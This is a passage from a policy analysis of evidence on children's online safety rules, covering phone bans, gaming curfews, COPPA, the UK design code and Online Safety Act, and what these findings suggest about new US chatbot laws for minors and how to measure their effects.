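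Every school in the district had the same ban, so Figlio and Özek compared the third of schools where pupils had used phones most before the ban to the third where they had used them least. They measured this earlier use from phone location data, subtracting the number of phones active in each school on staff-only days from the number active on a normal school day. The comparison probably understates the ban's effect, because pupils in the low-use schools also had to put their phones away.

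After the ban, phone activity in schools fell to about a third of its previous level. In the first year, the ban raised suspensions by about 12% and in-school suspensions of Black pupils by about 30%. The overall increase mostly disappeared in the second year, although in middle and high schools it had only begun to fade.

Test scores changed little in the first year, but in the spring tests of the second year they were 1.1 percentiles higher than they would otherwise have been, enough to move a typical pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. Unexcused absences fell in both years. Figlio and Özek estimate that better attendance could account for nearly half of the test score gain in middle and high schools.

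Older pupils use phones more, so the heavy-use group contains far more middle and high schools. The law that banned phones also required lessons on the effects of social media from sixth grade upward and made schools block social media on their networks, so part of the ban's apparent effect could come from those measures. When the researchers compared only schools with similar age groups, they got similar results, although the first-year rise in discipline was about a quarter smaller. They also had only one school year of test scores from before the ban, a short record for judging earlier trends.

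### Locked pouches

*The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of school phones so far. It examines fabric pouches for students' phones, which a school locks with a magnet in the morning and unlocks at the end of the day. Yondr, the leading supplier, gave the researchers its sales records for about 4,600 US schools. They used Callaway and Sant'Anna's method for staggered adoption to compare schools that began using pouches between the 2022–23 and 2024–25 school years with similar schools that did not.

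Phone signals from the schools with pouches fell by about 30% by the third year. Pupils' use must have fallen by more, because the signals include teachers' phones and some phones locked in pouches. Teachers reported that the share of pupils using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61% to 13% in these schools. The share also fell by 25 points in schools without pouches, many of which had brought in milder rules, so the fall was about 23 points larger in schools with pouches. Teachers gave the earlier figures from memory.

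The average effect on test scores was almost exactly zero, and the data rule out a gain of more than about 0.008 standard deviations. Unlike in Australia, weak enforcement can't explain much of this. If the pouches removed 80% of phone use and effects grow in proportion, removing all of it would raise scores by at most

0.008 / 0.8 = 0.01 standard deviations.

If they removed only 20%, the limit would still be 0.04. High school maths scores rose by about 0.024 standard deviations, or 0.9 percentiles, while middle school scores fell slightly. The study found no improvement in attendance, attention in class or online bullying.

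These results don't directly contradict Florida's. Most schools that bought pouches already told pupils to keep their phones out of sight, so the study mainly measures what physical locks add to a rule like Florida's. Results from elsewhere are also mixed. Allcott and colleagues cite studies that found higher test scores after bans in England, Spain and Rio de Janeiro but no academic effect in Sweden. In Norway, bans improved girls' grades and reduced bullying.

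### Why the first year can mislead

The phone ban in the Florida district began in August 2023, but suspensions didn't jump until September, when a grace period ended and schools started punishing pupils for using phones. Suspensions then more than doubled within a month. Many of them may reflect enforcement of the new rule rather than worse behaviour. Suspensions can fall again because pupils get used to the rule or because teachers apply it less strictly, and we can't tell which happened from suspension records.

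Benefits may also take time to appear. A pupil who attends more often and pays more attention learns a little more each month, but the gain may not show in test scores until the following year. But a first-year benefit can wear off, as the small one in South Korea did. An evaluation that stopped after a year would have underestimated the benefit in Florida and overestimated it in South Korea.

Sometimes an effect appears to change because the schools in the data have changed. In the pouch study, pupils' wellbeing was about 0.2 standard deviations lower than expected in the first year and 0.16 higher by the third, but these figures come from largely different schools. The first-year fall comes mainly from schools that adopted pouches in 2024–25, which the researchers could observe for only one year. The third-year gain comes from schools that adopted them in 2022–23, where wellbeing had barely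 changed at the start. So the data don't show that wellbeing fell and then rose among the same pupils or schools. The later schools may eventually see a similar gain, or pouches may have worked worse there. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate these explanations, and few of the schools had wellbeing surveys.

### The rest of the day

Neither American study followed pupils' phones home. A child who can't message friends at school may catch up with them in the evening, so

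change in total use = change during restricted hours + change at all other times.

If a ban removes 40 minutes of use at school and a pupil adds 30 minutes at home, total use falls by only ten.

The SMART Schools study in England (Goodyear and colleagues, 2025, *School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing*) compared 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 at 20 schools that banned recreational phone use and 10 that allowed it. Pupils at the schools with bans spent about 40 minutes less on their phones during school time, but the study found no clear difference in their total use on weekdays or at weekends.

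Pupils may have made up for the lost phone time after school. But the researchers surveyed each school only once, so they couldn't see whether anyone's use changed. If schools whose pupils used phones most were more likely to ban them, those pupils might have used phones even more without the ban. Total use also varies widely between children, so a difference of 40 minutes or less is hard to detect.

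Wellbeing was 0.48 points lower at the stricter schools, on a scale with a standard deviation of 9 points. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.05 points lower to 1.06 points higher. Allcott and colleagues cite an experiment in which leaving Facebook for four weeks raised adults' wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, which would be about 0.8 points on this scale. The English study can't rule out a benefit of that size, but it makes a large benefit from these school policies unlikely, unless the stricter schools had unhappier pupils to begin with.

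### Testing a break or a daily limit

Evaluators of a new time limit should measure children's use across the whole day and across all services. Under China's 2019 rule, each company monitored its own players, so a child who had used up 90 minutes in one game could in principle open another company's game. The 2021 rule largely closed that gap by letting minors play only during the same set hour. A separate daily allowance for each chatbot would leave the same gap, as would a compulsory break that a child can spend on another app.

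Evaluators also need to know which users are children. A survey of fewer than a thousand people with known ages gave a much clearer indication of whether the Chinese rule worked than seven billion hours of records, which couldn't show whether it did. Company records would also list a child playing on a parent's account as an adult. Comparing those records with children's own reports would help show how often that happens.

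Most children will never reach a generous limit, so evaluators should also report results separately for those who regularly exceeded it before it was introduced. They need a comparison group chosen in the same way, because heavy users tend to cut back anyway. Zendle and colleagues found that heavy play declined steadily among 10,000 profiles that were active in every week of their study, and that it declined similarly in a group from 2017, when no new rule came in. A company that looked only at its heaviest users before and after a limit could easily mistake this decline for an effect of the limit.

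China's rules blocked children from playing games, and the locked pouches kept them from using their phones. A reminder to take a break, like the one California requires of companion chatbots, is much weaker because a child can dismiss it. It will probably have a smaller effect on time use, so a study will need more children to detect it. Regulators should also measure sleep directly, since the large fall in internet use in China brought no detectable improvement in health or schoolwork.

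## What did rules on children's data and product design change?

Rules on data and design affect companies first, unlike gaming curfews or locked phone pouches, which restrict children directly. Researchers can measure some of these effects without surveying children, by counting videos, games or default settings. They have found large effects, but no study described here shows that children became safer.

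### Apps that sent children's data anyway

The oldest of these rules is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a US law passed in 1998. It requires services aimed at children under 13 to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting the child's personal information. Since 2013, personal information has included persistent identifiers, such as a cookie number that lets companies recognise the same user on different sites.

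Many apps seem not to have complied with the law. *"Won't Somebody Think of the Children?"* (Reyes et al., 2018) was an automated audit of thousands of Android apps. About 57% were potentially violating COPPA, according to a summary in *On the conformance of Android applications with children's data protection regulations* (2023). In a later audit of 451 apps, 67% sent identifiers to other companies.

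The audits counted different things, so these figures don't show that compliance got worse. Sending an identifier can also be legal, for example if a company uses it only to limit how often someone sees the same advertisement. An audit can record what an app sends, but not always what the recipient does with it. The 57% also doesn't show what COPPA achieved, because nobody knows what these apps would have collected without it.

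Both audits are now mainly of historical interest. In December 2018, campaign groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, about children's apps in Google's store. Within a year, Google had created two natural experiments by banning targeted advertising in those apps and settling a separate COPPA case over YouTube, which it owns.

### Children's videos after the YouTube settlement

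The FTC had accused YouTube of collecting identifiers from viewers of children's channels without their parents' consent. YouTube's parent company paid $170 million, and from January 2020 YouTube stopped personalising advertisements on videos "made for kids". It also switched off features such as comments, playlists and notifications for these videos.

Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *COPPAcalypse?*, studied 5,066 popular American channels, using difference-in-differences to compare children's channels with channels that made no videos for children. In the published version of *COPPAcalypse?*, children's channels released 18% fewer videos because of the settlement, and their views fell by 20%. They also reused more old material, and the share of their videos that were original fell by 9%. Together, these figures imply that the number of original videos fell by

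1 − (0.82 × 0.91) ≈ 25%.

The evidence that children's channels released fewer videos after the settlement is strong. Before the settlement, they and the other channels had followed similar trends. Some advertisers may have moved their money to the other channels, which would have helped those channels make more videos and exaggerated the effect. But Johnson and colleagues got almost the same result when they instead compared children's channels with the same kind of channels a year earlier.

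The 20% fall in views is less certain. The viewing data begin in October 2019, a month after YouTube announced the settlement, which leaves less than three months for checking earlier trends. The pandemic then began keeping children at home in March 2020, which may have affected views of children's channels differently from views of other channels.

The estimate also gives every channel equal weight, so it doesn't show that children watched a fifth less. The largest quarter of channels had no significant change in views. If those channels had 90% of all views and lost none, while each of the others lost 27%, the average channel would lose about 20% of its views, but total viewing would fall by only 2.7%.

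YouTube applied the new protections to videos made for children, regardless of who was watching, so a child who moved from a cartoon to an ordinary gaming video would lose them. Channels that made both children's and other videos cut the share made for children by 9.5 percentage points, although some may have just relabelled videos or aimed them at 13-year-olds. The data covered channels, not viewers, so they don't show whether children ended up watching more videos without the protections.

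### Games without targeted advertising

Google's ban on targeted advertising in children's apps took effect in September 2019. It went further than COPPA, which allows such advertising if a parent consents. Kircher and Foerderer (2024), in *Ban Targeted Advertising?*, compared Android games rated for ages 10 and up with games rated for ages 13 and up, which they treated as outside the ban.

The ban made games for younger children 16.7% less likely to get an update with new features and 10.9% more likely to disappear from the store. Affected developers also released 36.3% fewer new games. Only exceptionally popular and highly rated games received more updates than before.

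Some of the measured loss may be work that developers moved to games for older children. The comparison would count that work twice, as a loss in the affected games and a gain in the games they are compared with. The same double counting occurs when a VPN makes website visits appear to come from another state. However, Kircher and Foerderer also found the fall in updates when they used iPhone games as the comparison.

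Updates fell most for games that had collected more personal data and shared it with more advertising networks. The developers lost income, but some parents would be glad to see those games decline. The study can't show whether children were better off, because it didn't measure how much of their data companies still collected or what children did instead of playing the missing games. The YouTube study also didn't measure children's privacy or safety, only the supply of videos and a side effect on viewing.

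### Who gets the credit for 128 changes?

Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code applies to far more services than COPPA and protects everyone under 18. Wood (2024), in *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives*, counted 128 changes that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and early 2024 to protect children's privacy or safety. The number of changes announced per year peaked at 42 in 2021, the year the code took full effect.

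Only five of the announcements mentioned a law, and none mentioned the code, so Wood infers the code's influence from the timing and type of the changes. The code requires protective default settings, and 25 of the 42 changes in 2021 (60%) were to defaults or other built-in protections, compared with 38 of the 86 in other years (44%). For example, Instagram began making new accounts for under-16s private by default in July 2021, two months before the code's deadline.

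Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, told the US Senate about the company's treatment of children in October 2021, too late to have prompted that summer's changes. But the FTC had fined YouTube and TikTok's predecessor, Musical.ly, in 2019, and the EU had already proposed its Digital Services Act, which now bans advertising to children based on profiling. The dates alone can't separate the influence of these actions from that of the British deadline. Perhaps companies acted when they did because of the deadline, but chose what to change in response to pressure from several governments.

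Knowing where each change applied would help identify its cause. If a company changed its service only in Britain, the code would be the most likely cause. A simultaneous worldwide change could be a response to any of these pressures. Wood recommends that companies state which countries each change covers.

Counting announcements also gives a new help page the same weight as making millions of teenagers' accounts private. Wood asked 50 companies what they had changed and why, and only eight replied. In a follow-up covering 2024 to 2026, Wood counted 108 changes across 70 platforms, according to 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives* (2026).

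In those later years, the four big companies mostly added tools such as parental controls, which protect a child only if someone turns them on. *Regulation is working. That might be the problem* (Posos Devrani, 2026) argues that companies may be choosing measures that are easy to announce and hard to verify. Another possible reason is that the companies had already changed most of their defaults.

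### Asking the companies

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data regulator that wrote the code, used surveys of companies, parents and children for its *Children's code evaluation* (2023), without a comparison group. In late 2022, 29% of the companies that knew about the code said they had spent money because of it. Of the companies reporting costs, 85% said the code was entirely or mostly responsible.

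That is some evidence that the code caused changes, since companies should know why they spent the money. Their grasp of the code was poor, though. Given seven statements about it, fewer than 1% of companies correctly picked out the two true ones. A company that tossed a coin for each statement would get them all right about as often:

(1/2)⁷ ≈ 0.8%.

The ICO concluded that it was "impossible to know" how far the code was responsible for the big platforms' changes. It also found that 39% of children had given a false age to use a website. A 14-year-old registered as a 20-year-old would not get the private settings meant for under-18s.

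The ICO's *Children's code strategy* (2025) reports that eight platforms improved their practices after the regulator intervened, and that the changes affected at least 747,000 children. That figure counts children the changes reached, whether or not they benefited. The ICO attributes the changes to its work based mainly on interviews with three platforms and the views of its own staff.

The interviews are still useful because interviewers asked the companies what would have happened otherwise. Dailymotion, a French video site, said it would have improved its privacy information anyway, but later and differently. X, formerly Twitter, said that even without the ICO it would have stopped showing advertisements to under-18s, but it couldn't say whether it would also have stopped them from sharing their precise location. These companies were talking to their own regulator and may have overstated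 its influence, but their answers are more informative than a count of announcements.

### Harmful content after July 2025

The children's safety duties in Britain's Online Safety Act took effect on 25 July 2025, along with the pornography checks. Platforms must prevent children from seeing the most harmful content, including posts that promote suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and protect them from other material, such as bullying. Ofcom's *Children's online experiences research report* (2026) compares surveys from a few months before and after that date:

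| Seen in the past four weeks, ages 11–17 | March–April 2025 | November–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate content that upset, scared or disturbed them | 29% | 24% |
| Any harmful content on a list they were shown | 70% | 73% |
| The most harmful types | 30% | 31% |
| Bullying | 58% | 62% |

Ofcom suggests the fall in upsetting content may mean children saw less of the worst material. But the share who recalled seeing the most harmful types of content did not fall, and the share who recalled bullying rose significantly.

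The duties covered the whole country at once, so this is only a before-and-after comparison, and the single earlier survey was done at a different time of year. Publicity about the new law may also have made children more likely to recognise harmful content or mention it in a survey, which could hide a real improvement.

The share of children who named TikTok as a source of the most harmful content rose from 35% to 42%, while YouTube's share fell from 32% to 25%. These percentages must cover only the children who had seen such content, since just 31% of all the children had. Among all children, TikTok's figure rose from about 10.5% to 13% and YouTube's fell from about 10% to 8%.

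Among children with social media profiles, the share who said a platform had asked them to prove their age rose from 41% to 51%. But some platforms estimate age from a user's behaviour, and Ofcom warns that these systems may have missed large numbers of children.

Estimates of how many children get round age checks also differ widely. Only 5% of children told Ofcom they had done so, compared with around a third in a study by the charity Internet Matters, which Posos Devrani cites. Different questions may explain much of the gap, since some children may not think of giving a false birth date as getting round a check.

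The survey also shows that a platform's procedures can improve without much benefit to children. Of the children who reported harmful content to a platform, 27% were told it would investigate, up from 13%. But *Outcomes of Reporting Harmful Content Among 11-17-Year-Olds*, a Lisbon Council analysis of the same survey, found that platforms removed the content less often. Only 12% of the children who saw harmful content reported it to the platform, so both findings are based on a small group.

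Ofcom plans to keep monitoring what children see and do online. In 2024, it asked State of Life, a company that measures social impact, and researchers at the London School of Economics whether wellbeing surveys could show the effects of the new rules and how to account for other influences. Ofcom's first statutory report on content harmful to children was due by 26 October 2026, according to MLex's *UK Online Safety Act report to reassess children's exposure to online harms* (2026).

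### Do the announced features work?

In May 2026, Ofcom said that TikTok and YouTube had not committed to significant changes to the feeds they show children. Both companies replied that their feeds were already safe, according to STV News' *Some big tech 'still failing to take action on children's safety'*. Ofcom is considering using new inspection powers, which could provide better evidence than the companies' assurances or children's memories.

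Ma, Geissler and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features*, read 352 press releases and safety articles published by YouTube, TikTok, Meta and Snapchat from 2019 to 2024. The companies offered little evidence that their safety features reduced risks, and the features they announced sometimes did not match those available. This is another reason for caution about Wood's count, which also relies on company announcements.

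Ma and colleagues also describe an independent test by the researcher Edelson, who compared what Instagram and TikTok showed to a supposed 13-year-old girl and a supposed 23-year-old woman. Instagram's short-video feed, Reels, showed both of them similarly sexually suggestive videos. TikTok showed the teenager less explicit content than it showed the adult.

Including an adult user gives the test a comparison that Ofcom's survey lacks. If the two users behaved alike, their ages are the most likely reason for the difference on TikTok, and any age-based filter on Reels had little effect on this kind of content. But the test can't show how often real teenagers see such videos, and it doesn't cover teenagers who give a false age.

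It also doesn't show that TikTok is safer overall. In Ofcom's survey, children named TikTok more often than any other platform as a source of the most harmful content. That could be partly because more children use TikTok than Instagram, or because a filter that catches sexual videos misses posts about self-harm.

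## How far does this evidence carry over to AI chatbots?

The main chatbot laws for minors are too new for anyone to have measured their effects, and most of their provisions start in 2027. For now, the record of earlier laws is the best guide to what the new laws might do.

Campaigners on both sides of the debate over chatbot laws already cite social media. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wants to ban AI companions for minors, told a committee that "we can't rely on social media to regulate itself", according to his office. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and objects that many copy "ineffective social media approaches" such as age verification and blanket bans. That objection is too sweeping, because time on Pornhub roughly halved in states where the site restricted access, and China's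 tighter limit on gaming hours seems to have cut teenagers' internet use sharply. But chatbots differ from pornography sites and games in ways that could make similar rules work better or worse.

### What the rules require

California's first companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. They must tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to an AI, and remind them to take breaks. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

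In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a much stricter successor, SB 1119. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, supported the law, as Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets four defaults for children's accounts from July 2027:

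- no more than one hour in a single session
- no more than two hours a day across all of one operator's companion chatbots
- no use of earlier conversations in later ones, with some leeway for users aged 16 and 17
- no push notifications

Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will self-harm, it must either notify a linked parent or offer the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Operators can establish age from a signal sent by the user's operating system or app store, or give every user the children's protections.

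SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors. The deletion seems to take effect in January 2027, six months before most of the duties that replace them. If a company switches off its break reminders during those months, researchers could learn something about how the reminders had affected users.

New York passed a law on AI companions in 2025 with transparency and safety rules similar to SB 243's, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). Its second law, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), bans 12 kinds of "unsafe" features for minors, including flattery, claims to have human emotions and any suggestion of a personal relationship with the user. It covers any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in conversation, which seems to include general-purpose assistants. Companies may offer the banned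 features only to users they have confirmed are adults, and a user's claim to be over 18 isn't enough. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, about two months after the governor signed it, which leaves companies little time to prepare, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

The federal GUARD Act would go further, banning AI companions for minors and creating criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves. A Senate committee approved it unanimously in April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office, but it is not yet law. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* that the House passed a separate online safety package in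 June by 267 votes to 117. A Senate committee has since advanced rival proposals, some of which cover chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

In Australia, industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion chatbots to keep sexual and self-harm material from children. Britain's Online Safety Act, as passed in 2023, covers chatbots that search the web or let users share generated content, but not some private, one-to-one chatbots. Ministers have said they will close that gap. The EU's AI Act bans systems that cause significant harm by exploiting a person's age. The European Parliament has called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions in a non-binding resolution.

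### How many young people use chatbots

In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion, according to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). In a US survey by Common Sense Media, a children's media charity, nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion, according to OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots, new research shows* (2026).

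Built In, a technology news site, cites an older survey finding that 72% of teenagers had used AI companions. The difference between that figure and 33% doesn't show that use has fallen, because the surveys cover different ages and countries, and Built In counts general-purpose assistants as companions when people use them for personal conversation. Changing the definition between two surveys could create a larger apparent effect than most of the real effects found for earlier laws.

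### The closest earlier rules

Most of the new provisions resemble a rule that researchers have already studied:

| Chatbot provision | Closest earlier rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on companions for minors (GUARD Act) | Australia's minimum age for accounts | Most under-16s were still using the platforms three months later |
| Age checks before certain features (New York) | Age checks on pornography sites | Use fell at sites that complied, and some of it moved elsewhere |
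| Daily time limit (California) | Gaming limits in South Korea and China | Small or large falls in use, with no sign of better sleep or schoolwork |
| Memory and notifications off (California) | Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code | Companies changed many defaults, but nobody measured whether children were safer |
| Duties to prevent self-harm content (California, New York) | Britain's Online Safety Act | Children reported seeing the most harmful content about as often as before |

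Australia's experience suggests the GUARD Act would change little at first unless companies checked ages properly. Many children there kept their social media accounts because nobody had asked how old they were.

California's time limit has gaps similar to those in China's and South Korea's. About a third of Chinese minors got round China's gaming rule with a parent's account, and a Californian child could use a parent's laptop. The two-hour limit applies separately to each operator, so a child who uses three companies' chatbots can have six hours a day. The law also sets no minimum break between one-hour sessions. I therefore expect California's limit to have a smaller effect than China's, mostly among children attached to a single chatbot.

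The default settings will probably produce the clearest early change, because a company can switch off notifications on every child's account in one day. The British code doesn't show whether that helps children.

Neither break reminders nor crisis referrals have a close match among the earlier laws. For these provisions, the record predicts almost nothing.

### No fixed item to block

A harmful post exists before a child finds it, so the platform can delete it and a researcher can look at the same post. A chatbot, however, produces each reply for one user, and normally nobody else sees it.

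In one respect, the British results on harmful content understate what similar laws could achieve with chatbots. Social media platforms have to find harmful posts among everything that users upload. A chatbot company controls the system that writes every reply, so it can change what all its young users receive by changing that system.

But those results are uninformative about how reliable such a change would be. Deleting a post protects every child who would have seen it, while a chatbot's safeguard has to work again in each reply. Suppose it fails once in 1,000 replies and a child receives 100 replies a day. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one in 30 days is

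1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Failures may cluster in long or emotional conversations, so a few children may see many while most see none. SB 1119 addresses a related risk by requiring controls to stop a chatbot's memory from weakening its safeguards for children aged 16 and over.

Compliance will also be harder to judge. Researchers can easily check whether Pornhub asked for an identity document, but they may disagree about whether "you explained that really well" from a chatbot is encouragement or the flattery that New York bans. Two researchers could therefore read the same conversations and report different rates of compliance.

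### Homework and companionship in one place

States could restrict pornography sites without affecting children's schoolwork. But many children use one AI assistant for schoolwork, advice and company, so a rule aimed at one of these uses can affect the other two.

Take a pupil who spends 100 minutes a day getting help with homework from a chatbot and 50 minutes chatting to it as a friend. A two-hour limit removes 30 minutes, but which 30 depends on the order in which she does things:

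| | Homework | Companionship | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the limit | 100 minutes | 50 minutes | 150 minutes |
| After, if she does homework first | 100 minutes | 20 minutes | 120 minutes |
| After, if she chats first | 70 minutes | 50 minutes | 120 minutes |

The company's records of total time would look the same in both cases. The evidence from gaming limits therefore understates the side effects of chatbot limits, since an hour less of gaming doesn't take away any help with maths. It also doesn't show how much companionship a limit on total chatbot time would remove.

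The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a New York business group's response to an earlier version of the state's bill, warned that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools. The group opposes the regulation, but its concern is reasonable because the final law's definition is broad. Whether minors lose access depends largely on how companies respond. An assistant that stops flattering teenagers and claiming to have feelings can still help them with math. But a company might decide that a separate version for minors isn't worth the trouble and block them instead, as Character.AI did with open-ended chats in 2025.

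California State Assembly's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) would have kept children from using any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexually explicit interactions. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2025 and a year later signed SB 1119, which instead lets children use companion chatbots within limits.

### Fewer friends to leave behind

In the tipping-point model, Australian teenagers go back to social media because their friends are still there. A private chatbot works just as well for a child whose friends have all stopped using it, and a child who stops using it doesn't miss out on what classmates are saying.

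The Australian results therefore probably understate the chance that a well-enforced restriction on companion chatbots would last. Researchers could test this by asking teenagers how many of their peers would have to give up companion chatbots before they would do so themselves. If the answer is close to zero, a teenager who stops using them is likely to stay away whatever the others do.

Weak peer pressure doesn't guarantee that a restriction will work, though. People mostly watch pornography alone, yet viewing time fell by only about 10% after the American restrictions. A child who loses access to a chatbot may miss a particular AI character, whereas someone who can't open Pornhub can find similar videos on XVideos.

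Homework creates a different kind of peer pressure. If half the class uses an assistant to finish essays quickly, the rest have a reason to get round a restriction. A rule that removes only companionship features would probably be easier to sustain than one that keeps children off assistants altogether.

### Somewhere else to go

The pornography studies may understate how easily children could switch to another companion chatbot. Anyone with a suitable computer can download a model and run it with no operator checking ages or tracking hours of use. Few 12-year-olds will do that, but a small company can build an app on such a model and offer it to them.

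California's law covers small operators, but they will face less scrutiny. Companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt from independent safety audits until 2032, while other companies must get a first audit of their existing chatbots by 1 January 2029.

Restrictions on memory could encourage children to switch to chatbots that don't comply with the law. A companion that remembers months of conversation is hard to replace, so a child has a reason to stay with it. California's defaults switch off most of that memory, and New York bars a chatbot from using personal information that a minor shared in any earlier session. Children will therefore lose less by switching, and those who want a companion that remembers will have to look for one that doesn't comply.

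Whether this matters depends on how much worse the alternatives are. Imagine that a law halves the share of crisis conversations that covered chatbots handle badly, from 2% to 1%, while small apps that ignore the law mishandle 10%. If 20 of every 100 such conversations move to those apps, the number that go badly rises from 2 to

80 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.10 = 2.8.

In this example, the law does more harm than good if more than one conversation in nine moves. Even then, every covered company could truthfully report that its own chatbot had become safer.

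Laws would therefore work less well for AI companionship than the pornography evidence suggests. They may work better than it suggests for homework, because a child who can still use a good assistant for schoolwork has little reason to look for an obscure one.

### A product that changes during the study

A locked phone pouch does much the same thing in its third year as in its first, but chatbot companies frequently replace the models behind their products. SB 1119 requires a new risk assessment before each substantial modification.

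These changes can make a law's effect seem to disappear. Suppose 10% of chatbot replies to teenagers contain flattery, both in New York and in a state without a similar law. The law cuts New York's share to 4%. A year later, the company releases a new model, and 4% of its replies contain flattery everywhere. Difference-in-differences gives an effect of −6 percentage points in the first year and zero in the second. The company still obeys the law in New York, but the share in the other state has also fallen to 4%.

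Earlier findings about timing don't help predict when a chatbot law's effect would appear or how long it would last. South Korea's curfew seemed to lose its small effect within a few years, and Florida's phone ban took two years to raise test scores. A chatbot law's effect could also fade or arrive late, but only because of when companies released new models.

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025), one of the few evaluations of an AI-related law, shows how much this can matter. It examines sexual images that people make of others without their consent, often with AI. In April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the main sites for these images, closed.

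The researchers looked at three other sites and used each site's other pornography sections to build a synthetic control for its deepfake activity. Over the next five months, one site's deepfake section had about 737 more posts a week than its synthetic control. A request board on the forum 4chan had about 3,294 more, and the AI section of the third site had about 103 more. In placebo tests, each of these sections diverged more from its synthetic control than any of its comparison sections did from theirs. Two other categories on the third site, for fakes and celebrities, showed no significant change.

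Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure moved activity between sites instead of reducing it. Some of it probably did move, but MrDeepfakes had only 48,734 posts over about seven years, or

48,734 / (7 × 52) ≈ 134 a week.

The first site alone gained more than five times as many. People leaving MrDeepfakes can explain only part of the rise, unless it had become far busier than its average by the end.

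Better image generators are another likely cause. They make deepfakes easier to produce but help much less with most other kinds of pornography, so the other sections can't show how fast deepfakes would have spread without the law. Activity on the first site also began to rise in March, before the House vote. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the law's effects from those of the closure or of British rules that were coming into force around the same time.

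The study also couldn't test an important part of the law, because its data end eight months before May 2026, when platforms first had to remove images at a victim's request. It gives good reason to doubt that passing a law was enough to deter people, but it can't show what enforcement would do. A study of companion chatbots would also have trouble isolating a law's effect if it used video games for comparison, because new AI models could make chatbots more appealing while games stayed much the same.

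### Help that a rule might remove

The Gallup survey found that young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Chatbots may make some of them lonelier, but lonely people may also be more likely to turn to a chatbot. A restriction could help in the first case, but in the second it could take away some comfort without reducing the loneliness.

Earlier evaluations provide no evidence about this risk. The studies of age checks on pornography sites didn't examine whether users lost support. In Australia, too few children had stopped using social media for researchers to learn how losing access affects them.

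The details of the new laws could matter a great deal to a child in distress. New York bars chatbots from using information about a minor's mental or physical health if the minor shared it more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session. If a girl tells a chatbot on Monday that she has been hurting herself and asks on Wednesday how many painkillers are in a packet, the chatbot might not be allowed to take Monday's conversation into account. California's restriction on memory makes an exception for information needed to keep the child safe, but the New York law does not.

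Averages could easily miss this kind of harm. About 93% of the young people Gallup surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship. A restriction might make little difference to them, or even help them, while taking from the other 7% the only place where they talk about their problems.

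## Which outcomes should a chatbot rule be judged by?

No single number can show whether a chatbot rule helps children. The measures that respond quickly mostly describe the chatbots, while the ones that describe children's lives respond slowly and have many other causes. A regulator therefore needs several, and needs to know how each could mislead:

| Outcome | Definition | Data source | Main error | How a company could improve the number without helping children |
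|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age assurance | Share of minors treated as adults, and of adults treated as minors | Independent tests on people of known age | Volunteers don't try to cheat | Test mainly 10-year-olds and 40-year-olds |
| Self-harm and sexual prompts | Share of test conversations with an unsafe reply | Test-account audits | Invented conversations differ from real ones | Train the chatbot on known test prompts |
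| Time and night-time use | Minutes on all chatbots, and on the whole phone at night | Logs from children's devices | Logs miss other devices | Report only its own app |
| Emotional dependence | Score on a tested questionnaire | Surveys of children who used chatbots before the rule | A high score may not predict harm | Survey only the users who stayed |
| Help-seeking | Share of distressed children who turned to a person | Surveys | Children may not want to say | Show a helpline number more often and count that |
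| Wellbeing | Score on a standard questionnaire | Repeated surveys | Many other things affect it | Survey its happiest users |
| Serious harm | Self-harm treated in hospital, and deaths | Health records and case reviews | Records rarely mention chatbots | Look for fewer incidents |

### Minors missed, adults blocked

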